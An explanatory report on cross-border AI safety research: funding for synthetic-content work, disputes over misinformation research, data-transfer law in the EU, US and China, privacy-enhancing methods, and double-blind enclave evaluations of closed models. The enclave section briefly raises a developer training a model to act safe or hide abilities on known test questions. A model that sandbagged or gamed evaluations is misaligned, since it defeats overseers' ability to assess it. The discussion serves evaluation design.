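The Network announced its research agenda on synthetic content in November 2024, just before its first meeting. The US government's fact sheet on the launch (NIST, 2024) outlined the topics and reported more than $11 million in pledges. The full text followed in July 2025, after further work led by Australia and Canada. It covers safeguards that stop models from producing harmful content such as sexual images of children, tests of watermarks and provenance records, the spread of synthetic content and its effect on public trust, and new techniques. The members acknowledge having "very little understanding" of how synthetic content affects public trust. The agenda does not rank these areas and is not binding.

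Nine of the Network's ten members support the full text. The exception is the United States, although it was the Network's first chair and had announced the agenda. The text gives no reason.

| Funder | Pledge of November 2024 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| USAID, the US development agency | $3.8 million | Safe and responsible AI in partner countries, including research on synthetic content |
| CSIRO, Australia | A$2.2 million (US$1.42 million) a year | Identifying and reducing the risks of synthetic content |
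| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years | Detecting and preventing those risks, through its AI safety institute |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million | Scholarship in line with the agenda |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI companies and philanthropists | $1 million | Safeguards in the design, use and evaluation of models |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 | Support for the agenda in 2025 |

These sums total $11.27 million, counting one year of Korean and Australian funding. Including all four years of Korean funding raises the total to $16.67 million. USAID's contribution was the largest for the first year but the least specific to synthetic content, which was only one of its possible uses.

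It is hard to trace what the money has produced. The US government had terminated 5,800 USAID awards by late February 2025, according to Human Rights Watch (2025), and the agency closed that July, as Moore (2025) recounts in *When USAID Shut Down, Its Lessons Nearly Vanished. AI Helped Recover Them*. It is unclear whether USAID had paid out any of the $3.8 million by then. The AI Safety Fund invited proposals on synthetic content, but none of the 11 project titles listed in Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* mentions the subject. The 11 projects are worth over $5 million in total, and most concern biosecurity, cybersecurity or AI agents.

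South Korea has reported more activity. Its AI safety institute demonstrated deepfake detection to the science minister in October 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon Visits AI Safety Research Institute*. DigitalToday reported that the science ministry has also announced a project against deepfake crime with a budget of 30 billion won (roughly $20 million) until 2030. That budget is larger than all the pledges of November 2024 combined, though it may include some of the pledged money. The test of 16 detectors is the clearest joint result from two of the countries that made pledges. However, CSIRO announced it only four months after the pledges, so the researchers had probably done much of the work before the pledges were made.

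### The dispute over misinformation research

Governments broadly agree that AI-made sexual images of children are unacceptable, but they disagree about how to treat false statements in politics. In Singapore, ministers can order a publisher to attach a correction to a statement they consider false. In the United States, the Constitution protects much false political speech. Both countries belong to the Network, so a joint project that sorted posts into true and false would need a definition both could accept.

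The current US government objects to much of this research on principle. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14149* (2025) accuses the previous administration of censoring Americans by pressuring social media companies. Myers (2025), in *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation*, describes a related belief among conservatives that officials used researchers as proxies to get content restricted. On this view, the state suppresses speech it could not lawfully ban when it pays academics to label statements as false and platforms then remove those statements.

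The objection has some merit. Researchers who study false claims have to decide which claims are false, and they can be wrong. The field has also expanded to include "malinformation", which can be true but appears in a misleading context.

The US funding agency NSF has acted on the objection. Under its guidance (NSF, 2025), it will not support research to combat misinformation if the research could infringe free speech in a way that "advances a preferred narrative about significant matters of public debate". NSF has terminated existing grants on misinformation and does not allow appeals. By mid-May 2025 it had cancelled more than 1,400 grants, according to Myers. Most were about diversity, but scores were about online content.

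Researchers reply that they study how false claims spread, while companies decide under their own rules what to remove. Myers reports that there is no evidence that any of the studies led to censorship, and none of the grant summaries the New York Times reviewed contained calls for it. One cancelled project examined why repetition makes lies more believable. Another looked for ways to encourage users to check their sources, and users would still decide what to post.

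This answers the charge against these grants fairly well. A future government could still misuse such findings, but a funder could reduce that risk by forbidding grantees to ask platforms to remove content. Ending the research goes much further than is needed to meet the objection.

The dispute has also damaged cooperation between governments. In September 2025 the United States told European countries that it was ending agreements to detect and expose disinformation from states such as Russia, China and Iran, according to Meduza's *U.S. tells Europe it’s ending cooperation on combating foreign disinformation* (2025). James Rubin, who had led the US centre behind the agreements, estimated that they covered about 22 countries in Europe and Africa and called the decision a "unilateral act of disarmament". Darren Beattie, a senior State Department official, told The Independent that the administration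 was proud of the decision.

Foreign researchers have also faced personal risk under a US immigration policy that allowed officials to deny or revoke visas, and to detain or deport people, because of their work on subjects such as fact-checking. In July 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked the policy in a case that the Knight First Amendment Institute had brought for a coalition of researchers, according to the institute's *Federal Court Suspends Trump Immigration Policy Targeting Technology Researchers* (2026). Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy* reported that the judge thought the coalition was likely to show that the policy unlawfully targeted people for protected viewpoints.

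### Why provenance is easier to agree on

Research on provenance avoids much of this dispute because partners can test where a file came from without agreeing on whether its message is true. A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key signed a file and that nobody has altered it since. The check gives the same result in Washington and Singapore, whatever either government thinks of the content. It does not establish whether the content is true, because both genuine and synthetic recordings can be accurate or false.

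However, technical research can also lose funding for political reasons. One of the cancelled US grants, at the Rochester Institute of Technology, was for a tool to detect AI-fabricated videos and photographs. The Star's *US anti-disinformation guardrails fall in Trump's first 100 days* (2025) also mentions deepfake detection among the subjects of terminated grants. Eric Wustrow, a computer engineer in Colorado, lost funding for research on evading censorship in China. He suspected that officials had seen the word "censorship" and misunderstood it.

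If he is right, the description of a project may matter as much as its content. Researchers could probably protect some joint work by presenting it as research on whether files are authentic, a description that fits many detectors. But it doesn't fit research on how false claims spread or whether people believe them, so that work will depend more on countries still willing to fund it.

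## Which data researchers may send or open across borders

Researchers who study how false claims spread need records from the platforms that carried the claims, and those records describe real people. Much other research on AI safety depends on similar records, and the law often treats them differently once someone abroad can read them. EU law regulates transfers of personal data to any country outside the bloc, the main US rule concerns six countries, and Chinese rules depend largely on how many people the data describe.

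### Why removing names is rarely enough

| Data | Use in research | What can still identify someone |
|---|---|---|
| User conversations with chatbots | Finding harmful advice or flattery | Details that users mention about their lives |
| Attack transcripts | Finding out how people defeat safeguards | Account details and writing style |
| Platform data | Tracing how false content spreads | Times of posts and networks of contacts |
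| Health and biometric records | Testing medical models and deepfake detectors | A rare diagnosis, or the face or voice itself |
| Incident reports | Learning from failures | A date and place that match a news story |

In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries for researchers, with a number in place of each user's name. Within days, New York Times reporters had identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. Conversations with chatbots usually reveal more than search queries do. Suppose a user's conversations reveal that they live in a town of 40,000 people, have a job that one resident in 100 has, have an illness that affects one in 50, and belong to an age group that includes one in eight. If these traits are independent, only one person is likely to fit.

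Researchers can delete personal details such as age and illness from chatbot transcripts, but they may need them. Advice to skip a meal is harmless for most adults but dangerous for a teenager with diabetes, so without the age and illness, researchers can't tell whether the chatbot did anything wrong. Many teams therefore keep such details but replace names with codes and store the key separately. Lawyers call this pseudonymisation, and EU law generally still treats the result as personal data for whoever holds the key.

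### The European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, and its Chapter V governs transfers to other countries. Remote access can count as a transfer, so a professor in Boston who reads a file on a university server in Berlin needs much the same legal basis as one who downloads it.

The simplest basis for sending personal data out of the EU is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. *Reading the European Commission's Proposed Implementation of DSA Article 40* (Vermeulen, 2024) lists Canada, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the United States among the countries with such decisions. The US and Canadian decisions are of limited use to universities. The US decision covers only organisations that have joined a certification scheme, which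 most US universities cannot join, and the Canadian one covers only commercial organisations. Singapore and China have no adequacy decision.

Without an adequacy decision, universities mostly rely on standard contractual clauses, which are contract terms that the Commission has approved in advance. The sender must also assess whether the law of the recipient's country would let the recipient comply with them. This assessment can be harder than the contract. In May 2025 the Irish data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because the company had not shown that European users' data had protection equivalent to the EU's when staff in China opened it, and TikTok appealed. People can also consent to a transfer after learning of its risks, but regulators accept this only as an exception.

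The GDPR relaxes some other rules for research. With safeguards in place, scientists may reuse data collected for another purpose, keep it for longer, and sometimes skip informing each person. National or EU law can also permit research on health data without consent. None of these provisions exempts researchers from Chapter V's rules on international transfers.

Part of this may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. According to William Fry's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package*, they would define scientific research in the GDPR for the first time and confirm that reusing data for research is compatible with the purpose for which the data were collected. The Commission also proposed changing the definition of personal data. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* reports that the EU's data protection bodies opposed that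 change in February 2026 but supported a common definition of research. A later draft from the member states' side dropped the change to the definition of personal data, and France and Poland welcomed this in comments reproduced in Table.Media's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026).

Negotiators reached a provisional deal on the AI part of the EU's Digital Omnibus package on 7 May 2026. Legance's *What’s at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026) described the GDPR part as much more contested, and Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported the same split in June. Research teams therefore have to plan around the current GDPR. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data might not count as personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The ruling could help teams that share tables of test scores,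 but hardly those that share conversations in which users describe themselves.

### The United States

The main American restriction is a Justice Department rule, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (Federal Register, 2025). Since 8 April 2025, it has limited access by "countries of concern" to bulk data about Americans. CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule* lists these countries as China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba.

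The rule also applies to "covered persons" with close ties to those countries, such as a university in Shanghai. A foreign company is also a covered person if countries of concern own half of it, according to Morrison Foerster's *An Unprecedented Cross-Border Data Regulatory Regime* (2025). A Chinese student living in Boston normally is not a covered person, because the rule treats people in the United States as US persons.

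| Data about Americans | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other "'omic" data, for example on proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as voiceprints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a device number | 100,000 people |

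These thresholds apply to the total data a US sender gives the same recipient within 12 months. If a dataset mixes several types of data, the lowest of their thresholds applies. Anonymised, coded and encrypted data count too, so records anonymised thoroughly enough to fall outside the GDPR may still fall under the American rule.

The rule covers four kinds of deal, which the University of Utah's *DOJ Bulk Access Data Rule* lists as data brokerage, vendor agreements, employment agreements and investment agreements. Data brokerage means selling or licensing data, or a similar commercial arrangement, and the rule bans it with covered persons. It allows the other three if the US side meets federal security requirements, but bans all four for bulk 'omic data. The rule does not cover data that a covered person sends to an American.

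The rule concerns commercial deals, so much academic cooperation falls outside it. In one of the rule's examples, an American scientist exchanges bulk 'omic data with a co-author in a country of concern while they write a journal article. No money or other benefit changes hands, so the exchange is not data brokerage. In another example, a university in a country of concern pays for an American's study and requires the underlying data in return, which the rule forbids.

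Work under a federal grant is also exempt, but only within the scope of the grant. In an example from the rule's text, which CustomsMobile reprints, a US institution with federal money for genomic research hires a foreign laboratory and gives it access to the data. The exemption does not apply because the laboratory is a covered person and the grant does not extend to the contract.

Federal health databases have a stricter limit, which applies even to unpaid collaborations. In April 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) barred institutions in the six countries, including China, from its controlled-access repositories, which hold genetic and clinical records.

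### China

China's current rules, the *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (translated in Hao, 2024), date from 22 March 2024. A sender may need a security assessment by the national internet regulator, a standard contract filed with the authorities, or a certificate from an approved body. The requirement depends mainly on how many people's data the sender has exported since 1 January of the same year.

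| What leaves China | What the sender needs |
|---|---|
| "Important data" | Security assessment |
| Sensitive personal information on 10,000 people or more, or other personal information on at least a million | Security assessment |
| Sensitive personal information on fewer than 10,000 people, or other personal information on 100,000 to a million | Standard contract or certificate |
| Only non-sensitive personal information, on fewer than 100,000 people | None of the three |

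Sensitive information includes health, biometric and financial details and anything about children under 14. Operators of critical infrastructure face stricter rules. Exporters that need none of the three mechanisms must still comply with China's general privacy law, which often requires separate consent to send data abroad.

"Important data" are data whose misuse could harm national security, the economy or public safety. The definition is broad, but according to Pillsbury's *China Cross-Border Data Controls*, a sender must seek an assessment on this ground only if authorities have identified the data as important, either directly or in a public notice. JD Supra welcomed this approach because it reduces the risk of exporting important data by accident, and noted that assessments are now valid for three years instead of two.

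According to WilmerHale's *China Finalizes Rules to Ease Data Export Compliance Burden* (2024), China's data-export exemption for academic cooperation covers only data that contain no personal information and no important data. A Chinese team could use it to send a language model's scores on a public benchmark, but not users' conversations with the model. Sacks, Zeng and Webster (2024), in *Moving Data, Moving Target*, concluded that the 2024 rules eased the burden on many businesses but left the regulator strong authority over high-risk areas.

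### Opening platform data under Article 40

Rules on transferring data matter only to researchers who have data, and large platforms hold much of what they need. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers access to some of it. The research must contribute to understanding "systemic risks" in the EU, such as illegal content or harm to elections, minors or mental health.

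Researchers apply directly to the company for public data, such as visible posts, and need no university affiliation. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, a third of it for failures on data access. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that X accepted 4.7% of applications in May 2024 and turned away researchers outside the EU, citing data protection. The Commission rejected that reason. The law does not limit where researchers live, and the platform itself must make any transfer comply with the GDPR. Under the decision, X also may not forbid qualified researchers to collect public posts automatically.

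Data that outsiders cannot see, such as who viewed a post or how the platform ranked it, require vetting by a national regulator. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. The researchers apply through an EU portal, either to the regulator in their own member state or to the one where the platform is established. A team with no EU institution has only the second option.
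2. The platform's home regulator makes the decision. Every applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and promise to publish the results free of charge. The team must also disclose its funding, show that it needs the data, and explain how it will protect them.
3. Within 80 working days, the regulator either sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data or tells the researchers why it will not. It can take longer if it gives reasons, for instance because data would leave the EU or because sharing them might threaten the EU's security.
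4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the ground that it does not have the data or that access would endanger its security or confidential information. The regulator decides. A platform that disagrees with the decision can then ask for mediation, which the regulator may decline.
5. The researchers receive the data or work with them in a secure environment that they cannot copy from.

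Teams outside the EU can therefore take part. The 2024 draft of the procedure would have required regulators to consult data protection authorities about countries without an adequacy decision. The final version makes this consultation optional, but the request must still address how the transfer will comply with the GDPR. Global Partners Digital (2026) warned that formal openness does not give researchers outside well-resourced institutions meaningful access.

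International teams face further restrictions after approval. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, decides on applications for data from most of the large platforms. Under its guidance, *Article 40 DSA* (2025), researchers must apply separately for each platform and apply again to add a team member. They may not show the data to colleagues outside the approved team, use them for another project or give them to a journal's reviewers. A study of one rumour on four platforms would need four applications, and other scientists could not check its raw data without applying themselves.

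Early results are discouraging. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their team at two Dutch universities applied for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator refused on 19 February 2026 because the application failed on five of seven points. The team had not proved its vetted status, because its documents were in the wrong language. Goanta and Iamnitchi conclude that an Article 40 request is a legal procedure rather than a research application, and that a university's lawyers and security staff have to help from the start. If a team spans several universities, the universities also need contracts with each other about liability.

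The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), citing a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller, reports that none had succeeded by mid-September. One of the earliest applications came from AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning research group that wants to know whether Google's AI summaries keep readers away from news sites. It is hard to judge from a few dozen applications in a new procedure's first year how well it will eventually work, but a doctoral student cannot yet rely on it for a three-year project.

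On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine. The resulting obligations apply by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect outside researchers to gain a way to request OpenAI's data, but it is unsettled whether this includes conversations in which ChatGPT does not search the web. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" of the search engine. If that argument fails, researchers studying harmful advice may be unable to request many of the conversations they need, since these probably involve no search.

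### One project in four countries

Suppose universities in Germany, the United States, Singapore and China want to pool 200,000 real conversations to study harmful advice. They cannot rely on Article 40 to get them, so volunteers donate their chat histories. Each team has 50,000 conversations from 50,000 residents of its own country, and 12,000 of those residents mention their health. The teams want to store all the conversations on a server at the German university and read them from all four countries.

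Collecting the conversations is lawful if the volunteers properly consent, and in Germany that consent would normally have to cover health details explicitly. The volunteers' consent does not cover the spouses, colleagues and patients they write about, so the German team would need another legal basis for those people's data or would have to remove it.

| Step | Status | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
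| American records go to Germany | Allowed | If the deal is commercial, the contract must forbid passing the data on to covered persons in a further such deal |
| Singaporean records go to Germany | Allowed with safeguards | The recipient must be legally bound to comparable protection, usually by contract |
| Chinese records go to Germany | Needs approval | A security assessment, because at least 10,000 people's sensitive information would leave China |
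| American and Singaporean teams read the pool | Needs a contract | Standard clauses, with an assessment of local law |
| Chinese team reads the pool | Needs a contract, and probably fails in practice | The German university must show that Chinese law would not undermine the protection |
| Chinese partner pays for access to the American records | Barred | More than 10,000 Americans' health data are involved |

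Once the American records are on a server in Germany, the GDPR applies to how the German university handles them, even though they describe Americans. A researcher in Boston could then need a European contract to read conversations that came from Boston. The American team can avoid this by keeping a copy of its own records.

If the Chinese team pays nothing and the teams only write a paper together, the US rule probably does not stop the Chinese team from reading the American records, however sensitive they are. The GDPR would still be an obstacle as long as the team reads them on the German server. If the American university hired the Chinese laboratory to label conversations, that would be a vendor agreement, which is lawful only if it meets the federal security requirements. The teams should therefore settle who pays whom before they move any data.

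The Chinese team could avoid the security assessment by sending health details from 9,000 people instead of 12,000, which would require only a standard contract or certificate. If it sent no sensitive information, it would need none of the three mechanisms, because 38,000 people is well below the threshold of 100,000. But the count applies to the whole university, so another department's exports could push the total over a threshold.

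The teams would probably pool 150,000 conversations from three countries. The Chinese team could grade its own 50,000 with the same instructions and send only totals. These fall under the exemption for academic cooperation if they identify nobody and are not important data. There are more elaborate ways to analyse data without moving them. Even with the simple method, if the Chinese totals looked odd, nobody abroad could read the conversations to find out why.

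### What the rules protect and what they cost

People tell chatbots things they would not tell their families, so a stolen or sold collection of such conversations would be useful for blackmail. The US Department of Justice defends its rule on related grounds, arguing that hostile states can buy or otherwise obtain Americans' data in bulk and use it against the country. In 2020 the Chinese company Kunlun sold the dating app Grindr under pressure from US officials, who reportedly feared that its records of users' sexual orientation and HIV status could be used for blackmail.

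Surveillance by friendly states is also a concern. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two earlier data arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance powers. A university's involvement doesn't guarantee that data will be protected either. In the Cambridge Analytica affair, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge gathered data on up to 87 million Facebook users through a quiz app, and a political consultancy then used it.

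The rules do not prevent theft, so they protect less than their supporters may hope. In 2015, hackers whom US officials linked to China stole the records of more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office. The theft is a reason to improve security at universities as well, but it hardly justifies handing over similar records voluntarily.

Evidence of how data transfer rules hinder research comes mostly from individual cases. *Science* reported in 2019 that Finland's public health institute had stopped sending data to an NIH diabetes study after the GDPR took effect, because NIH could not give the guarantees that the institute believed the law required. US government bodies in particular have difficulty signing standard clauses, because doing so means accepting the jurisdiction of European courts. CAISI, the US member of the Network, might have the same difficulty if a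 European institute wanted to send it real users' conversations. The Network's published tests mostly avoided the problem by using prompts that researchers had written or collected for testing, so they provide little evidence of how models treat actual users.

Some of the difficulty comes from caution rather than law. The outright bans are fairly few: selling or licensing bulk American data to covered persons, any covered deal with them over bulk 'omic data, and access to NIH's controlled repositories from the six countries. Most other transfers in the four-country project need a contract, an assessment or an approval. These steps take time and can fail, but a university is wrong to call all such transfers illegal.

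University lawyers still have reasons to refuse. The university would pay any fine, while most of the benefit of a joint study goes to others, so a lawyer risks much less by blocking a lawful project than by approving an unlawful one. The University of Utah tells researchers to contact its security office before they give any external entity bulk data about Americans, although the federal rule mainly concerns six countries. This check is sensible if the office answers quickly, but it becomes a ban in practice if the office has no time to distinguish a co-author in Singapore from a paying customer in Shanghai.

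## Privacy research and methods that leave data where they are

A team that is not allowed to send its records abroad can sometimes send results calculated from them. In the four-country project, the Chinese team would do this by grading its own conversations and sending only totals. Privacy-enhancing technologies, which are methods for computing on data while limiting what anyone learns about the underlying records, extend this idea to harder calculations. Governments have reason to fund research on these methods together, both because privacy is part of what makes AI trustworthy and because the methods let partners cooperate on data that cannot legally leave its home country.

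### Federated learning

Developers normally collect all their training data in one place. In federated learning, they leave the data where they are and send the model there. Suppose hospitals in two countries want to train a model to recognise a rare disease. A coordinator sends both hospitals the same untrained model. Each trains it for a while on its own patients' records and sends back only the changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The coordinator averages the changes, usually giving more weight to the hospital with more records, and sends out the updated model for another round. If a hospital with 10,000 records would raise a parameter by 0.6 and one with 30,000 would raise it by 0.2, the weighted average is a rise of 0.3.

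*Towards Federated Graph Learning for Collaborative Financial Crimes Detection* (2019) links the appeal of federated learning to laws such as the GDPR and HIPAA, the US health privacy law, which make it difficult to gather records in one place. But a model's parameters can carry traces of the records used in training. Qi, in *Meet the Final Winners of the U.S. PETs Prize Challenge*, explains that personal information can leak if someone eavesdrops on the training or extracts it from the finished model. A hospital with very few patients is especially exposed, because its updates to the model reflect only those patients. Secure aggregation protects the training process, and differential privacy can protect the finished model.

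### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets a group compute a total without its members revealing their individual numbers. Suppose Germany, Singapore and the United States have each counted the chatbot conversations in their collections that contain harmful advice. Each pair of countries agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts. The coordinator sees only the altered counts, and the random numbers cancel out when it adds them together.

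| Country | True count | Secret numbers | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 412 | +641, +208 | 1,261 |
| Singapore | 287 | −641, +975 | 621 |
| United States | 530 | −208, −975 | −653 |
| Total | 1,229 | 0 | 1,229 |

The secret numbers cancel out, so the total is exact. Real systems use much larger random numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, like a clock, so that nobody can learn anything about a country's count from the number it sends. The same procedure works for changes to a model's parameters.

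If Singapore's connection failed after the other two countries had sent their numbers, the sum would be meaningless, so practical systems include a way to recover the missing secrets. The method also needs enough participants. Any two of the three countries, working together, could subtract their own counts from the total and learn the third country's count. With only two countries, each would learn the other's count from the total.

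### Differential privacy

Even a correct total can give someone away. If a country publishes a count of 530 on Monday and 531 on Tuesday, after a single volunteer joined the study, anyone who knows the volunteer learns that a chatbot gave this person harmful advice. Differential privacy guards against this by adding random noise to the result, and its definition says exactly how much protection the noise gives. A procedure *M* is differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one person and any set *S* of possible results,

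Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) in *S*] + δ

Here *M* is the whole calculation, including the noise. The left side is the probability that the published result falls in *S* when the calculation uses one of the datasets, and the right side limits how far this probability can exceed the one for the other dataset. A smaller ε (epsilon) tightens the limit and gives more privacy. Researchers usually set δ (delta), a small allowance for exceeding that limit, far below one divided by the number of people in the data.

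With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, no result is more than e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely with a person's record as without it. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that their neighbour was in the data could be at most 62% sure after seeing the result.

One person can change a count by at most 1, so adding Laplace noise with a scale of 1/ε is enough for ε-differential privacy. If ε is 0.5, the scale is 2 and the standard deviation is 2√2, or about 2.8. Suppose three countries each publish a count with this noise and a reader adds them up. The errors are independent, so the total has a standard deviation of √3 × 2.8, or about 4.9. If the countries use secure aggregation instead, nobody sees the separate counts, so the total needs noise only once and its standard deviation stays at about 2.8. Each country can add a fraction of the noise before it sends its number. Because it knows its own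 fraction and could subtract it, cautious partners add slightly more.

An error of 4.9 hardly matters in a total of 1,229, but it is large if the countries are counting a rare failure that occurred nine times. The difference also grows with the number of countries. With 25, the total from separate counts would have five times as much noise.

Each published result weakens the protection. Ten results with ε = 0.5 may together guarantee only ε = 5, and then the curious reader could go from 50% to over 99% sure. Partners therefore have to negotiate a "privacy budget" in advance and agree on who may use it.

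### The US–UK prize challenges

The American and British governments tested combinations of these methods in a joint competition that began in July 2022. It had a prize pool of $1.6 million, according to the UK government's *UK and US launch innovation prize challenges in privacy-enhancing technologies*. NSF's *Winners Announced in First Phase of U.S.-UK Privacy-Enhancing Technologies Prize Challenges* reports that 12 of 76 papers won awards in the first round. Teams then built working systems, which rival "red teams" attacked.

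One task was to detect suspicious international payments when a messaging network holds the transactions and banks hold the account details. The other was to predict each person's risk of infection in a pandemic. Both used synthetic data, according to UKRI's *Privacy Enhancing Technologies (PETs) Prize Challenges winners*. The messaging network Swift and its partners supplied the payment data, and the University of Virginia supplied the pandemic data, which covered a simulated population of over 7 million.

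All the leading US teams used differential privacy, and most added encryption. The judges compared each system's accuracy with that of an ordinary model trained on all the data in one place. Qi gives no scores, but the Rutgers University team that won the US payments task reported no significant loss of accuracy. The top US red team, from ETH Zurich, found that the pandemic systems did much worse. They were no better than models that each data holder could have trained alone, which would also have given more privacy.

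The ETH team also attacked the payment systems successfully. Banks held a "flag" on each account showing whether something was wrong with it, and the team could recover this flag with near-perfect accuracy. Visa's research group, another competitor, had pointed out that the flag was the only extra information the banks contributed, so the attacks exposed what the systems were supposed to hide. ETH did not specify in its summary which of the four finalists' systems it broke. The red teams had full access to the code, which a real attacker might lack. Anthony Cardillo, a doctor who won second prize for his attacks, regarded the underlying techniques as "rock-solid" and looked for subtle mistakes in how teams had programmed them.

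NIST concluded that the challenges had shown some techniques becoming more practical, which seems fair for the work on payments but hardly for the work on pandemics. The competition also barely tested the legal side of cooperation, because DrivenData, the company that ran the tests, simulated the separate data holders on its own platform, and no real person's records had to stay in a particular country.

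### Use across borders since the challenges

In its closing post on the collaboration (*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, 2024), the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit saw a shift from theoretical discussion towards greater uptake. The best examples are in medicine. Pati and colleagues reported in 2022 that 71 sites on six continents had together trained a model to outline brain tumours. The scans, from 6,314 patients, never left the sites. MedPerf, a platform for testing medical AI, sends models to hospitals and returns only the results. Trask, Messing and colleagues note in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that MedPerf has since also tested encrypted imaging models.

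Finance has moved more slowly. In September 2025 Swift reported experiments with 13 banks in which a federated model was twice as good at spotting known fraud as a model trained on one bank's data, but the comparison still used artificial transactions. Hospitals may have found it easier to start because they want to publish their findings, whereas banks compete with one another and have less to gain from showing how they catch fraud.

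### Lawful basis, sabotage and lost detail

Keeping records in their home country can avoid the rules on transfers, but each participant still needs a legal basis for using its own records. The trained model may also count as personal data, so sending it abroad could itself fall under the transfer rules. The European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Encrypting records doesn't exempt them from the US rule on bulk data.

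Participants can corrupt the result, deliberately or by accident. A hospital that labels healthy patients as sick will make the shared model worse, and secure aggregation prevents the coordinator from inspecting individual contributions. Researchers are adapting defences that check contributions without revealing them. A simple check could reject a count of 50,000 from a country with 10,000 conversations, but it would accept a false count of 300. According to NIST, much of this research had not yet reached the software libraries that teams use.

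Researchers who receive only totals from abroad also lose detail, so they can't notice a kind of harm that nobody thought to count. Noise affects small groups most, including speakers of minority languages, about whom safety researchers often know least. It therefore makes sense for each team to study a sample of its own records closely before the partners agree on what to count.

### How a secure enclave hides both the model and the test

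Testing a closed model creates a different confidentiality problem, because the institute wants to keep its questions secret and the developer wants to keep the model's weights (its parameters) secret. If the institute sends its questions through the developer's ordinary interface, the developer can see them, and they may end up in training data, even by accident. Xu and colleagues, whom Trask and colleagues cite, found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer could also train a model to behave safely, or to hide its abilities, on those particular questions. The institute could run the test itself if it had the weights, but developers rarely hand over such valuable files.

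A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot look into. Trask and colleagues describe how two organisations can use one for a "double-blind" test:

1. One side rents a machine with an enclave and starts it. This side can switch the machine off but has no other special power over it.
2. As the software loads, the chip computes a hash of each layer and signs the hashes with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer built into the chip. Both sides check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to use.
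3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the institute uploads its questions and scoring code. Everything travels encrypted. The chip also encrypts the enclave's memory, with a key that exists only while the enclave is running.
4. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it. Either may black out sensitive parts if software confirms that the hidden code uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
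5. The enclave runs the test, sends the score to whoever the two sides have agreed on, and shuts down.

A hash shows only that software is unchanged, so the institute also needs to know what the software does. Ideally, the institute can rebuild the program from public source code and get the same hash.

### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a first trial that used a public model and public data in place of secret ones. The UK institute and Anthropic tested GPT-2, an old model, on five rows of a biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes. The computation took just over one minute, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing what to run, even though they were all on the same call.

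In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test with real secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, call it the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary "frontier class" model. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, inexpensive system from 2025. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, two outside bodies ran tests with PySyft, the non-profit's software for managing such evaluations. AVERI, a research institute that evaluates AI, used unreleased prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons on subjects such as chemical weapons and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts on harmful content in a Singaporean context.

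Isaac and colleagues state that Google could not see the prompts. Trask and colleagues are more cautious in their technical report, noting that AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code because some of it was too difficult to rewrite with open components. AVERI agreed to go ahead anyway. They add that outsiders could not fully rebuild the enclave's operating system to check it.

The test ran on Google's cloud, and Google's own service signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. The usual argument for trusting an enclave is that the cloud provider and the chipmaker are unlikely to conspire against a customer, but this is weaker if the provider also owns the model under test. There is no sign that Google tried to see the prompts, but an institute that wanted to rely on the hardware more than on the developer should use a neutral cloud and an independent verifier.

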